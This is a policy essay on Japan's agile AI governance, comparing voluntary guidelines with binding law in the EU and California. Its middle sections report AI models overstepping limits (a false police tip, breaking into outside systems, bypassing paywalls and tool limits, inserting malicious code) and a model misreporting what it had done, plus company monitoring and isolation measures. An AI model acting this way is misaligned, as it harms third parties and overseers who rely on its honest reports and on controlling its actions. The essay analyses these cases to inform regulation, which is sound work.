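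A rise of 21 points also doesn't automatically make a rule obsolete. A duty to make AI refuse to help with a biological attack suits a model at any score, but a list of approved safety tests might be out of date after 7 points. This is a good argument for METI's preference for stating goals and leaving the methods open.

Nearly 17 of the 18 months passed before the working group first met. The outline reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* came only a month after that meeting. The act's review clause sets no date for the review.

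On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi asked for a fuller version of the Basic Plan by the following summer, according to the Cabinet Office. KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* reports that the government adopted the second plan in July 2026. A fixed date for reviewing the law would probably save more time than faster drafting.

The plan is easier to revise partly because it requires very little of companies. Japan can update it every year, but changing the instrument that carries penalties takes an act of parliament. For binding rules to be updated quickly, parliament would have to write the duty into the statute and let ministers update the technical details.

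### Detecting a false police tip

On 7 October 2026, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police that one of its AI models had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police website, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Fortune and The Business Times reported that the model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and that the tip had been treated as spam. They also reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

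Two days later the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic described four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the model's web tool

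Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified those agencies, briefed the White House and said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

The harm was observable, but in practice only the developer could recognise that AI had caused it. A pedestrian hit by a robot knows what happened and can complain, whereas the police had a worthless message on a site that anyone can write to, and no obvious way to tell that software had written it. METI's idea of learning from complaints does not work when the people affected don't know that AI was involved.

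*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the tip to 18 July and reports that Anthropic took more than two months to find out. The police were notified after 81 days. At least 62 of those days passed before the company knew, so at most 19 passed between discovery and notification. A law requiring a report within three days of discovery would therefore have saved at most 16 days. Most of the delay came from a failure of monitoring, which a reporting deadline alone would not have fixed.

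A more serious case took longer to find. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the company had overlooked until August, when it came across them while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

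Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no further case as serious as the first four.

This is much better evidence of honest reporting than a company's description of its own policies. Anthropic disclosed embarrassing facts, including a flaw in its own investigation. It also changed its methods, as the inner loop requires. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

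Still, one company's openness doesn't show what other developers leave out. Outsiders also depended on Anthropic's judgement of which cases were serious, and a search in which Claude reviews other Claude models may share their blind spots. Preparing for an outside review exposed a gap in Anthropic's first search before the reviewers had received the transcripts. But METR had access under an agreement that initially ran for eight weeks, and Anthropic said both sides would have to agree to extend it.

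Japan's draft bill would probably not have brought the Philadelphia case to the government's attention, even if the case had happened in Tokyo. The bill would require providers to report serious harm, and this tip caused almost none. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest class of model, so it might also fall below the bill's capability threshold. Yet the case contained a useful warning about monitoring that also applies to stronger models.

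### OpenAI cancels a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to introduce in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

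The cancelled model had commercial value because it was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI gave it up after testing it against a safety standard and finding that it fell short, so the inner loop worked before release. The company went back to work and released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That was less than two months after the cancellation, and no government could have examined the problem and rewritten a rule in that time.

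The case therefore shows that a company can stop itself when money is at stake, but not that companies will do so reliably. OpenAI chose the tests and the passing standard, and could have changed either. Its public explanation only compared the model with its predecessor, so outsiders can't tell from it how much deception OpenAI would accept. Zeff described such cancellations as rare.

Other decisions that summer varied more between companies. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI paused some work on models in August over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies may have judged their own models correctly, but outsiders had no common test to check this, and a developer that stops alone may lose customers to one that continues. Both were also preparing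 to go public, which gave them reasons to avoid a scandal and to keep releasing products.

### The case for letting the rules move

The dispute over computing thresholds is one of the best arguments for an agile approach. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used at least 10^25 calculations. California's law starts at 10^26, according to the working group papers summarised by Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Legislators like such thresholds because a company can know before training whether the law will apply.

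But as methods improve, developers need less computation to train a model of a given ability. Suppose the amount needed halves every year (an invented rate). A model that takes 4 × 10^25 calculations to train today is well above the European line of 10^25. In two years, a developer could train an equally capable model with exactly 10^25 calculations. Soon afterwards, a new model could match it with fewer, falling below the line while being just as dangerous. Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it work for longer or in teams, which does not change the training figure.

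A fixed threshold can also become too strict. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models above it, including models far behind the frontier that pose little new risk. These companies would then have to file paperwork, while the law would not cover smaller models with a dangerous capability.

Thresholds are still useful because computation is easier to measure than danger, and nobody can fully test a model's abilities before it exists. Officials can reasonably use a computing threshold to decide which models to test first, as long as they can revise the number and add models that fall below it. The European threshold only creates a presumption, and the European Commission can change it without asking parliament for a new act.

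The Japanese outline's test of ability, which may exempt specialised services that pose little risk, is more closely tied to the danger. But a company can't be sure how the test applies to it until the government explains how it will measure ability. The government could put the tests and numbers in ordinances with a fixed review date.

Developers also know things that officials could not have written into a law in advance. In early 2025 a legislator might have thought of banning help with weapons, but was much less likely to define how an AI agent should behave when a task requires a tool it has no permission to use. OpenAI discovered through testing that GPT-6.1 Astra handled this situation badly. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of transcripts that it could search.

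Companies can act on such knowledge immediately. During testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks while it improved its network controls, monitoring and alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as people intend. It delayed some larger training runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August after setting stricter requirements.

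The strongest argument for agility is that some of these failures taught developers something while doing little harm. A false tip that the police ignored led to a better understanding of how agents misuse websites, which developers can apply before agents do more important work. If every disclosed mistake brought a heavy fine, companies would have less reason to search their records so thoroughly. METI's call for society to tolerate failures is reasonable in such cases, provided that the company reports them and fixes the cause.

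### When there is no second cycle

The cycle depends on correcting the mistakes that monitoring reveals, which may be impossible after a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. When OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as Samaa TV reported. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but other people can copy published weights and remove the safeguards.

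Biology is an even clearer example. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentioned that Stanford researchers had used AI to create a synthetic virus in a deliberate experiment. But if someone used AI to make a dangerous virus that spreads between people, switching off the model would not stop the outbreak.

Trial and error becomes a problem when the first failure may be both permanent and very large. Irreversibility alone is not enough to reject it, since nobody can unsend a false police tip, yet the police lost little.

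For such risks, a clean record is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that ten releases pass without one is 0.99^10, or about 90%. If the risk per release is only 0.1%, that chance is about 99%. Officials would therefore most likely see a clean record after ten releases in either case, even though the risk per release is ten times higher in the first. A disaster might happen before they had seen enough releases to tell the two cases apart.

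The evidence has to come from sources such as tests, near misses and studies of what a model could help an attacker do, rather than from experience of the harm itself. A review by Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo, summarised by KeAi Publishing, cautioned that voluntary compliance offers weak protection against rare but severe events.

METI's exception for nuclear power could be extended to the risks of frontier AI. But if governments wait for a catastrophe before extending it, the exception will come too late to serve its purpose.

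Testing AI models may cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by models from Anthropic and OpenAI during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Most came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Axios. A rule requiring more tests therefore also needs to require that the models being tested are properly isolated.

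### Models that stay inside the company

Many of the incidents of 2026 happened during testing or internal use, so a rule that takes effect when a company offers a service to the public would have applied too late. Cancelling a release doesn't remove the risk, because the company can still use the model for its own programming or research.

METI relied partly on customers, published ratings and competition to put pressure on companies. These pressures have almost no effect on an AI model that outsiders cannot use and may not know exists. The company's own staff then have to discover any problem, decide how serious it is and persuade their managers to stop.

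OpenAI's precautions suggest that internal use needs rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August, when OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use. It also isolates such models more strictly and monitors everything they do, including their written reasoning.

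These measures show that checks before internal use are practical at a leading developer. They don't give outsiders the right to see whether the company follows them, and Japan's bill probably wouldn't either, since it covers only service providers.

Extending the law to every internal experiment would be excessive. Researchers train many small models, and some deliberately build badly behaved ones to study how to correct them. It would be better to intervene when a company gives a very capable model access to the internet, to important internal systems or to the work of training its successor. The model can do damage from that point on, whether or not anyone outside the company has bought access to it.

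### The distance between Tokyo and the developers

Most leading frontier developers are foreign, which is a further problem for Japan. Wang and Yokoyama explain that non-binding guidance can influence companies in Japan because ministries and organised business work closely together and companies care about compliance and reputation. That helps explain why METI trusted guidelines, but it gives little reason to expect guidelines to have the same influence on a developer in California with few staff in Tokyo. Some companies have already declined to cooperate with the government's inquiries.

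The bill's coverage of foreign services would help, because a developer that wants Japanese customers would have to accept Japanese duties. But the government cannot easily inspect a data centre in Texas or stop people abroad from using a model to attack a Japanese hospital. If an incident occurs, a company may also attend most to the authorities that can most affect its business.

Japan could gain influence by being useful to developers. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's subcommittee on AI and web3 (2025), in an urgent proposal on Japan's AI Safety Institute, wanted developers around the world to commission the institute to evaluate frontier models before announcing or releasing them. The institute would work with other organisations at first and gradually build its own technical capacity. Officials would learn about risks earlier than they would from a report after an accident. However,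 developers could choose not to commission an evaluation, so the arrangement is least reliable for the models that most need evaluating.

According to BNN Bloomberg, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked to other G7 governments in September 2026 about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before release. Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. Shared evaluations would spare developers from repeating the same tests in every country and give Japan information it could not easily obtain alone. But the Financial Stability Board cannot compel its members to follow its recommendations, and a similar board for AI would need the backing of national laws to stop a release.

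### Repairs that would fit the model

METI's model allows stronger controls than Japan has used so far. None of the additions below requires officials to prescribe how developers train their AI, but each restricts developers at a point where mistakes may be impossible to correct later.

| Addition | Failure it would repair | What it would leave unsolved | Fit with METI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
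| Tests before release or risky internal use | Learning only after irreversible harm | Dangers that nobody knows how to test for | Fits METI's acceptance of advance approval and stricter law for some high risks |
| Incident deadlines | Slow reporting of known incidents | Incidents the company has not detected | Fits, since the law sets the time limit and the company chooses its monitoring |
| Emergency powers | Waiting through recommendations while harm spreads | Published weights and models beyond Japan's reach | Fits if the powers are temporary and courts can review them |
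| Fixed dates for reviewing the law | A slow start to the outer loop | Weak political will | Fits METI's call for periodic review |

Testing AI models before release would do the most to prevent irreversible harm. The statute could, for example, require a developer to show that its model does not give meaningful help with a biological attack, and let the developer propose the test method. The AI Safety Institute could then repeat some of the tests or have a trusted foreign institute do so. Agile governance already includes some advance checks, since METI certifies lenders' credit checks before they use them.

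The law would also need to state which test results would block a release. Otherwise, a company could complete every test, publish a worrying result and release the model anyway. Google's objection to duties before release has some merit, because delay deprives users of some benefit and officials may be too cautious. But on Epoch AI's trend, a month's wait corresponds to little more than one index point. That delay is justified for a model with a plausible route to mass harm, but not for every chatbot.

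Rules that set deadlines for reporting incidents should also require developers to look for them. A developer might have to search its agents' records at set intervals and report any break-in within three days of discovering it. The rules should cover unauthorised access to outside systems even when it causes no damage. In line with METI's leniency proposals, officials could protect companies that report promptly from penalties for honest mistakes.

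Emergency powers would let officials bypass the bill's slow sequence of recommendation and order. If an AI agent were spreading from one hospital network to another, officials should not have to wait for the provider to ignore a recommendation. They could, for instance, order the provider to suspend the service for 72 hours while experts investigate, and would need a court's approval to extend the suspension. Officials would consult companies, users and other experts after the first decision to avoid delaying it.

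These powers are compatible with METI's exception for uncertain risks, under which the authorities would not immediately pursue a company that had acted responsibly, because suspending a dangerous service is different from punishing its developer. The government could stop the service first, decide later whether anyone was at fault, and still treat a company leniently if it had taken good precautions and told the truth.

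## Whether agile governance is a reason to keep rules non-binding

A government can revise a rule often and still punish companies for breaking it. People who argue about agile governance often assume that a rule must be voluntary to change quickly.

### Four combinations

| | Built for regular revision | Seldom revised |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | California's frontier AI law, whose definitions a state agency must review every year | Japan's Companies Act |
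| Non-binding | Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, updated twice in their first year | Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, issued in 2019 |

According to METI's minutes of a meeting on 1 September 2021, a member of its study group considered the Corporate Governance Code agile because its revisions had reflected actual disputes, and said that the Companies Act was not agile.

Voluntary documents can become rigid too. The Social Principles were already seven years old in June 2026, when the government proposed in its draft AI Basic Plan to consider what form they should take. Another member of the study group gave an older example. From the late 1980s, investors in Japanese partnership funds adjusted their contracts whenever a dispute arose. METI's predecessor then helped to organise the market, which made it easier to enter. But anyone who departed from the usual arrangement now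 aroused suspicion, and the contracts became very hard to change.

In 2021 METI wrote that AI governance should rely mainly on soft law, at least for now. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) gives three reasons for the policy: Japan needs AI to cope with labour shortages, legislation is slower than the technology, and detailed rules could stifle innovation. These are good reasons to promote AI and to keep technical detail out of statutes, but they don't show that a company should face no penalty for missing a broad goal, such as preventing its model from helping with a biological attack. METI's first report had used the same concern about speed to argue for binding goals.

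### Binding rules with revisable parts

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign still has to show the European Commission that it meets the duties by other adequate means.

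Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's approach is close to METI's original design, in which the law would set goals and companies could depart from a guideline if they explained why.

In July 2026, the EU amended the act for the first time, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The main change postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. One reason was that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the requirements applied, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

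The amendments also made some rules stricter. Since 2 December 2026 the act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU's AI Office also gained a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models remained in force.

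The postponement supports the view that a legislature can impose detailed duties too early. But the EU delayed the duties companies were not ready for, kept others and added new ones, so the act could be revised even though it was binding.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to Enterprise AI World's *California Becomes First State to Pass Landmark AI Regulation into Law*, it covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update these definitions. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the law as "designed to evolve".

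According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), California requires the larger developers to publish a safety framework and can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. This makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise. In METI's terms, the company designs its own inner loop and can be fined for not running it. However, a company can avoid fines by writing an undemanding framework. The maximum fine is also small. For a developer with sales of $10 billion, the European maximum would be 300 times as large.

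Legislators weakened SB 53 before they passed it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the concessions, which included cutting the maximum fine from $10 million and limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Developers would also give the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models they use internally, instead of publishing the assessments.

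SB 53 did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law makes a loss of control over a model reportable only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

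On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom gave state agencies until 16 November to develop recommendations on wider incident reporting, compulsory independent checks and "kill switches". New Californian laws ordinarily take effect the following January, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). A bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators agreed to start it sooner.

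California's SB 53 shows that a binding rule can miss incidents it was meant to cover and take a long time to correct. Japan's draft bill could miss the same kind of incident because it also relies on reports of serious harm. But the gap in SB 53 came from its definition of an incident, and a voluntary code with that definition would have missed the same incidents.

### The charge that agility excuses inaction

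Chizuru Suga, the METI official whose division organised the study group, was one of the first people to warn that agile governance could produce weak rules. At the meeting in September 2021, Suga said that the idea could easily lead to the mass production of unenforceable guidelines. To avoid this, Suga wanted the group to connect agile governance to regulatory reform, auditing and corporate governance.

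Several members had similar concerns. One supported soft law but wanted hard law to provide certification and sanctions, so that companies would have a reason to take part and somebody could check what they did. Another said there were more and more dubious cases of "comply and explain", in which companies said or did something and never followed up. A speaker summing up the discussion warned that if the group did only what it could immediately, it would end up with nothing but guidelines.

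Suga told members that METI should not hesitate to propose a law if they concluded one was necessary. Four years later, METI's fourth report still called for reform of sanctions and liability.

Japan has also relied on soft law to manage AI's risks and changed its legislation to encourage AI's use. In *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7 Presidency*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Hiroki Habuka distinguished "regulation on AI", which manages its risks, from "regulation for AI", which helps people use it.

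Japan changed thousands of binding rules to make room for new technology, so the slowness of lawmaking can't fully explain why it used guidelines to control the risks. This is the best evidence for the charge that agile governance serves as a reason to keep rules non-binding. Japan's different treatment of the two tasks is partly explained by their difficulty, since deleting a requirement for a visual inspection is easier than drafting a new safety duty.

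Political convenience also played a part. In early 2024 the ruling party and the government's AI strategy team both recommended regulating large foundation models, but a year later the government's study group did not. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Habuka attributed the change partly to the complexity of AI risks and the difficulty of assessing advanced models, and also mentioned Donald Trump's repeal of American AI policy and the ruling party's loss of its majority in Japan's 2024 election. The difficulty of assessing models is a reason to make rules easy to revise. The election results may explain why the government avoided a difficult bill, but they have no bearing on whether voluntary measures work.

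Academic research supports parts of the charge. *Japan's Developing Agile Governance*, Oberlaender's paper for a conference in August 2026, used qualitative content analysis to identify recurring themes in four METI reports. The reports shared four visions: innovation centred on people, regulation that adapts to risk, cooperation between government and business, and alignment with international norms. Oberlaender concluded that Japan had reframed global ideas about trustworthy AI to favour flexible rules, experiments and competitiveness, and that the reports helped to legitimise an incremental approach.

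This kind of analysis can show how officials justified a policy, but not whether they would have chosen it without that justification or how companies behaved afterwards. Reports can also legitimise a sensible policy.

In *Risk Sciences*, Wang and Yokoyama reviewed why Japan chose to promote AI and what this had achieved, drawing partly on their team's surveys in several countries. According to KeAi Publishing, Yokoyama said Japan's urgency came from "the economic and social cost of AI going unused", not from the risks of using it. After the AI Promotion Act, personal use of generative AI rose sharply and trials within companies approached international levels, but small firms still lagged behind large ones in using AI. These results measure adoption, so they are little evidence of whether the guidelines made AI safer.

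The two researchers also warned that writing promotion into a statute could make it harder to add regulation later. The outline of penalties in November 2026 is evidence against this, but the warning may still prove partly right, because the working group that produced the outline left the basic policy of promotion unchanged.

### Administrative guidance

Japan's reliance on voluntary rules is much older than agile governance. Under a practice called administrative guidance, ministries ask companies to do things that no law requires. In 1965, for instance, the steelmaker Sumitomo Metal refused advice from METI's predecessor to cut production. It gave in after the ministry threatened to use its power over imports to restrict the company's supply of foreign coking coal.

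Officials have less freedom to apply such pressure today. Since 1994, the Administrative Procedure Act has prohibited them from treating a company unfavourably for not following their guidance. They now have to rely more on companies' concern for their reputation and close ties with ministries, which Wang and Yokoyama described.

The government can also exert influence through public money. According to Baker McKenzie's *Is Japan's AI Governance Really Soft*, contracts can make AI guidelines a condition of public funding, which puts the guidelines between soft and hard law. Yoshinaga describes a similar effect in procurement, where rules issued in May 2025 apply the principles of the AI Guidelines for Business to the generative AI that ministries buy.

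Administrative guidance was strongest when ministries controlled something a company needed, so it is a poor precedent for rules that the government has no leverage to enforce. A frontier developer in California needs much less from the Japanese government than a Japanese steelmaker did in 1965.

### The defence of soft law

Habuka and others make three main arguments for keeping rules non-binding: existing laws still apply, Japanese companies follow guidance even when it isn't binding, and early regulation may target the wrong thing.

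In CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, Habuka explained that a company whose use of AI breaks data protection, copyright or product safety law faces the penalties in those laws. The EU can act when a company fails to follow a required process, while Japan generally enforces the law only when harm has occurred.

This approach is reasonable for many everyday uses. A customer who loses money because of a faulty credit system cares about the loss, not whether the bank kept the right paperwork. The approach is much less suitable for catastrophic risks, where officials need to intervene before any harm occurs.

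In CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), Habuka worried, like the government's study group, that Japanese companies may be "too compliant" and that a new law would put them off AI. Following official guidance can also reduce a company's risk of being sued. Yoshinaga adds that companies fear damage to their reputation far more than legal penalties. They also know that they could lose government support or face stricter rules if they ignore guidelines. Leading firms feel committed to guidelines they helped to write as members of government commissions.

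Some good evidence supports the argument that binding rules can aim at the wrong thing. Japan's study group had already rejected regulating models by size alone when it consulted the public on its draft report. In January 2025, before the group published the final version, the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a powerful model that was comparatively small and cheap. A law that covered only the largest models might have missed it. But this is an argument against a size threshold, and Japan could have written a binding duty based on what a model can do.

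Habuka knows the subject unusually well but is not neutral. Habuka wrote METI's papers on agile governance and by March 2025 headed an association of nearly 100 companies. In slides from January 2024, *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation*, Habuka listed "No strong reason to regulate AI" as part of the background to Japan's strategy. If that judgement is correct, voluntary rules are sensible whether or not anyone revises them often, but if AI does need regulating, frequent revision won't make up for the lack of enforcement. The disagreement is therefore largely about how dangerous AI is and whether companies will control the danger without being forced to.

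### Whether companies comply

Neither Habuka nor Yoshinaga gives figures for how many companies follow the AI guidelines, so the evidence on compliance is mostly indirect.

Some evidence supports keeping rules non-binding. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) reports that foreign companies' video generators produced imitations of well-known Japanese works. Requests from the government and the party led to some improvements, even though Japan's AI law had no penalties. Companies can evidently respond to informal pressure when the complaint is public and they want Japanese customers.

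Other evidence points the opposite way. Some companies did not cooperate with the government's AI inquiries, and some admitted complying only formally with the Corporate Governance Code. Neither example gives a compliance rate for AI, because the government has not said how many companies refused and the code covers a different subject.

An overall rate would be of limited use for frontier AI in any case, because if one leading developer refused, much of the risk could remain uncontrolled.

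The claim that Japanese companies are very compliant also weakens the case against binding rules. A company that already follows the guidelines would lose little if the most important parts became law, provided that the law was clear. The law would mainly affect companies that ignore the guidelines. Binding rules should still be narrow, because vague duties may lead a cautious company to abandon a harmless project while a careless one carries on.

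Habuka also warned that under voluntary disclosure, the public may criticise companies for what they reveal, while those that refuse to cooperate escape scrutiny. He proposed handling sensitive information carefully and not collecting it in order to criticise companies. A penalty for refusing would also help, because companies would no longer be safer withholding information.

### What business and the ruling party asked for

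Business federations wanted flexible rules whether or not they were called agile. DIGITALEUROPE's *Tech7 Joint Statement* (2023), which technology federations from the G7 countries published in April 2023 just before the G7 digital ministers met in Takasaki, does not mention agile governance. In it, the federations called for industry-led international AI standards and cross-border regulatory sandboxes. They opposed government demands for source code or algorithms as a condition of market access, and rules that mandated particular technologies.

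In June 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy explicitly linked agility to voluntary rules. It welcomed the government's plan to review AI rules continually, but said that changing regulations impose costs on companies from product planning to launch. It therefore wanted self-regulation based on guidelines to be the norm.

The unpredictability of frequent rule changes is a better argument for voluntary rules than the slowness of legislation. If a binding rule can change at any moment, a company may invest heavily in a design that soon becomes illegal. A member of METI's study group also worried that engineers would spend all their effort keeping up with frequent changes. The government could reduce this problem by keeping the main duty stable, updating the technical tests on fixed dates and giving companies time to adapt. The schedule would need an exception for emergencies.

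The federation also wanted companies that follow guidelines to face less liability and lighter penalties when something goes wrong. Otherwise, it said, they would have no incentive to follow soft law. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that reputation is enough to make companies comply.

Reducing liability in this way could encourage companies to follow a demanding, up-to-date guideline. If the guideline were weak, reducing liability would mainly leave victims with less compensation. California has chosen a compromise for voluntary audits, which, according to Moses, a court can treat as relevant to a company's liability but not as conclusive.

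The Liberal Democratic Party used the idea of agile governance to argue for stronger law. In the May 2026 white paper, its subcommittee on AI and web3 wrote that Japan had few effective ways to deal with AI problems that existing laws did not cover. It wanted the government to stop waiting for a serious accident before drafting legislation. The party's "responsible agile governance" included rapid, continual updates to statutes as well as active use of soft law.

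The subcommittee asked the Cabinet Office to consider measures, including penalties, against malicious companies that ignored requests under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act. It feared that in an emergency Japan would know less than the United States, Europe or China, whose governments had broader powers to demand information. It also wanted the government to keep considering whether developers of AI that is important to society should report on their safety arrangements.

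The party still wanted Japan to become an "AI-driven" country, and most of the white paper is about promoting AI. But it shows that agile governance need not mean voluntary rules. The white paper probably also influenced the draft bill. Six months later, the government outlined penalties for refusing to provide information, and three members of its working group had served on the subcommittee's working group.

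### Telling a sincere use from a convenient one

A government that sincerely practises agile governance and one that only wants to avoid regulation may publish the same guidelines at first, but they are likely to act differently when the guidelines fail.

| What to look for | Sincere use | Convenient use | Japan by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for legislating | Officials set a test and a date in advance | Officials promise to act "if necessary" | A general test, that voluntary efforts are not enough, but no date |
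| Response to refusal | The government adds duties and publishes how many companies refused | The government repeats its requests | Penalties outlined, but no figures on refusals |
| Direction of change | Rules become stricter where risks grow and looser where they are unnecessary | Rules only become looser | Mostly looser, with exceptions for smartphone platforms and frontier AI |
| Speed | New controls move about as fast as deregulation | Only deregulation has deadlines | Firm deadlines mainly for removing obstacles |
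| Evidence of compliance | Outsiders check what companies do | Companies describe their own policies | Mostly companies' own accounts |

Japan's record is mixed. The government decided to prepare penalties after some companies refused to cooperate, as one would expect if it were using the model sincerely. If it had only wanted an excuse to avoid binding rules, it could have issued another guideline. However, the review was slow to start, and concern about AI-assisted attacks may have prompted it more than any planned evaluation did.

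Counting stricter and looser rules is only a rough guide, because one duty to prevent biological attacks matters more than hundreds of references to floppy disks. Checking whether companies follow the AI guidelines would give better evidence. Outside auditors could test whether 200 companies, half of which sell AI to the government, can stop an AI agent that behaves abnormally. If 80% of the suppliers could do so but only 40% of otherwise similar companies could, procurement would probably be having an effect and reputation alone would not be enough. If 90% of both groups could, the case for relying on guidelines would be much stronger, at least for ordinary business uses.

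For frontier AI, the most useful evidence will be how officials treat a company that refuses to cooperate. If parliament passes the bill in 2027 and a major developer then withholds information about a dangerous model, the government can either issue an order or return to requesting voluntary cooperation.
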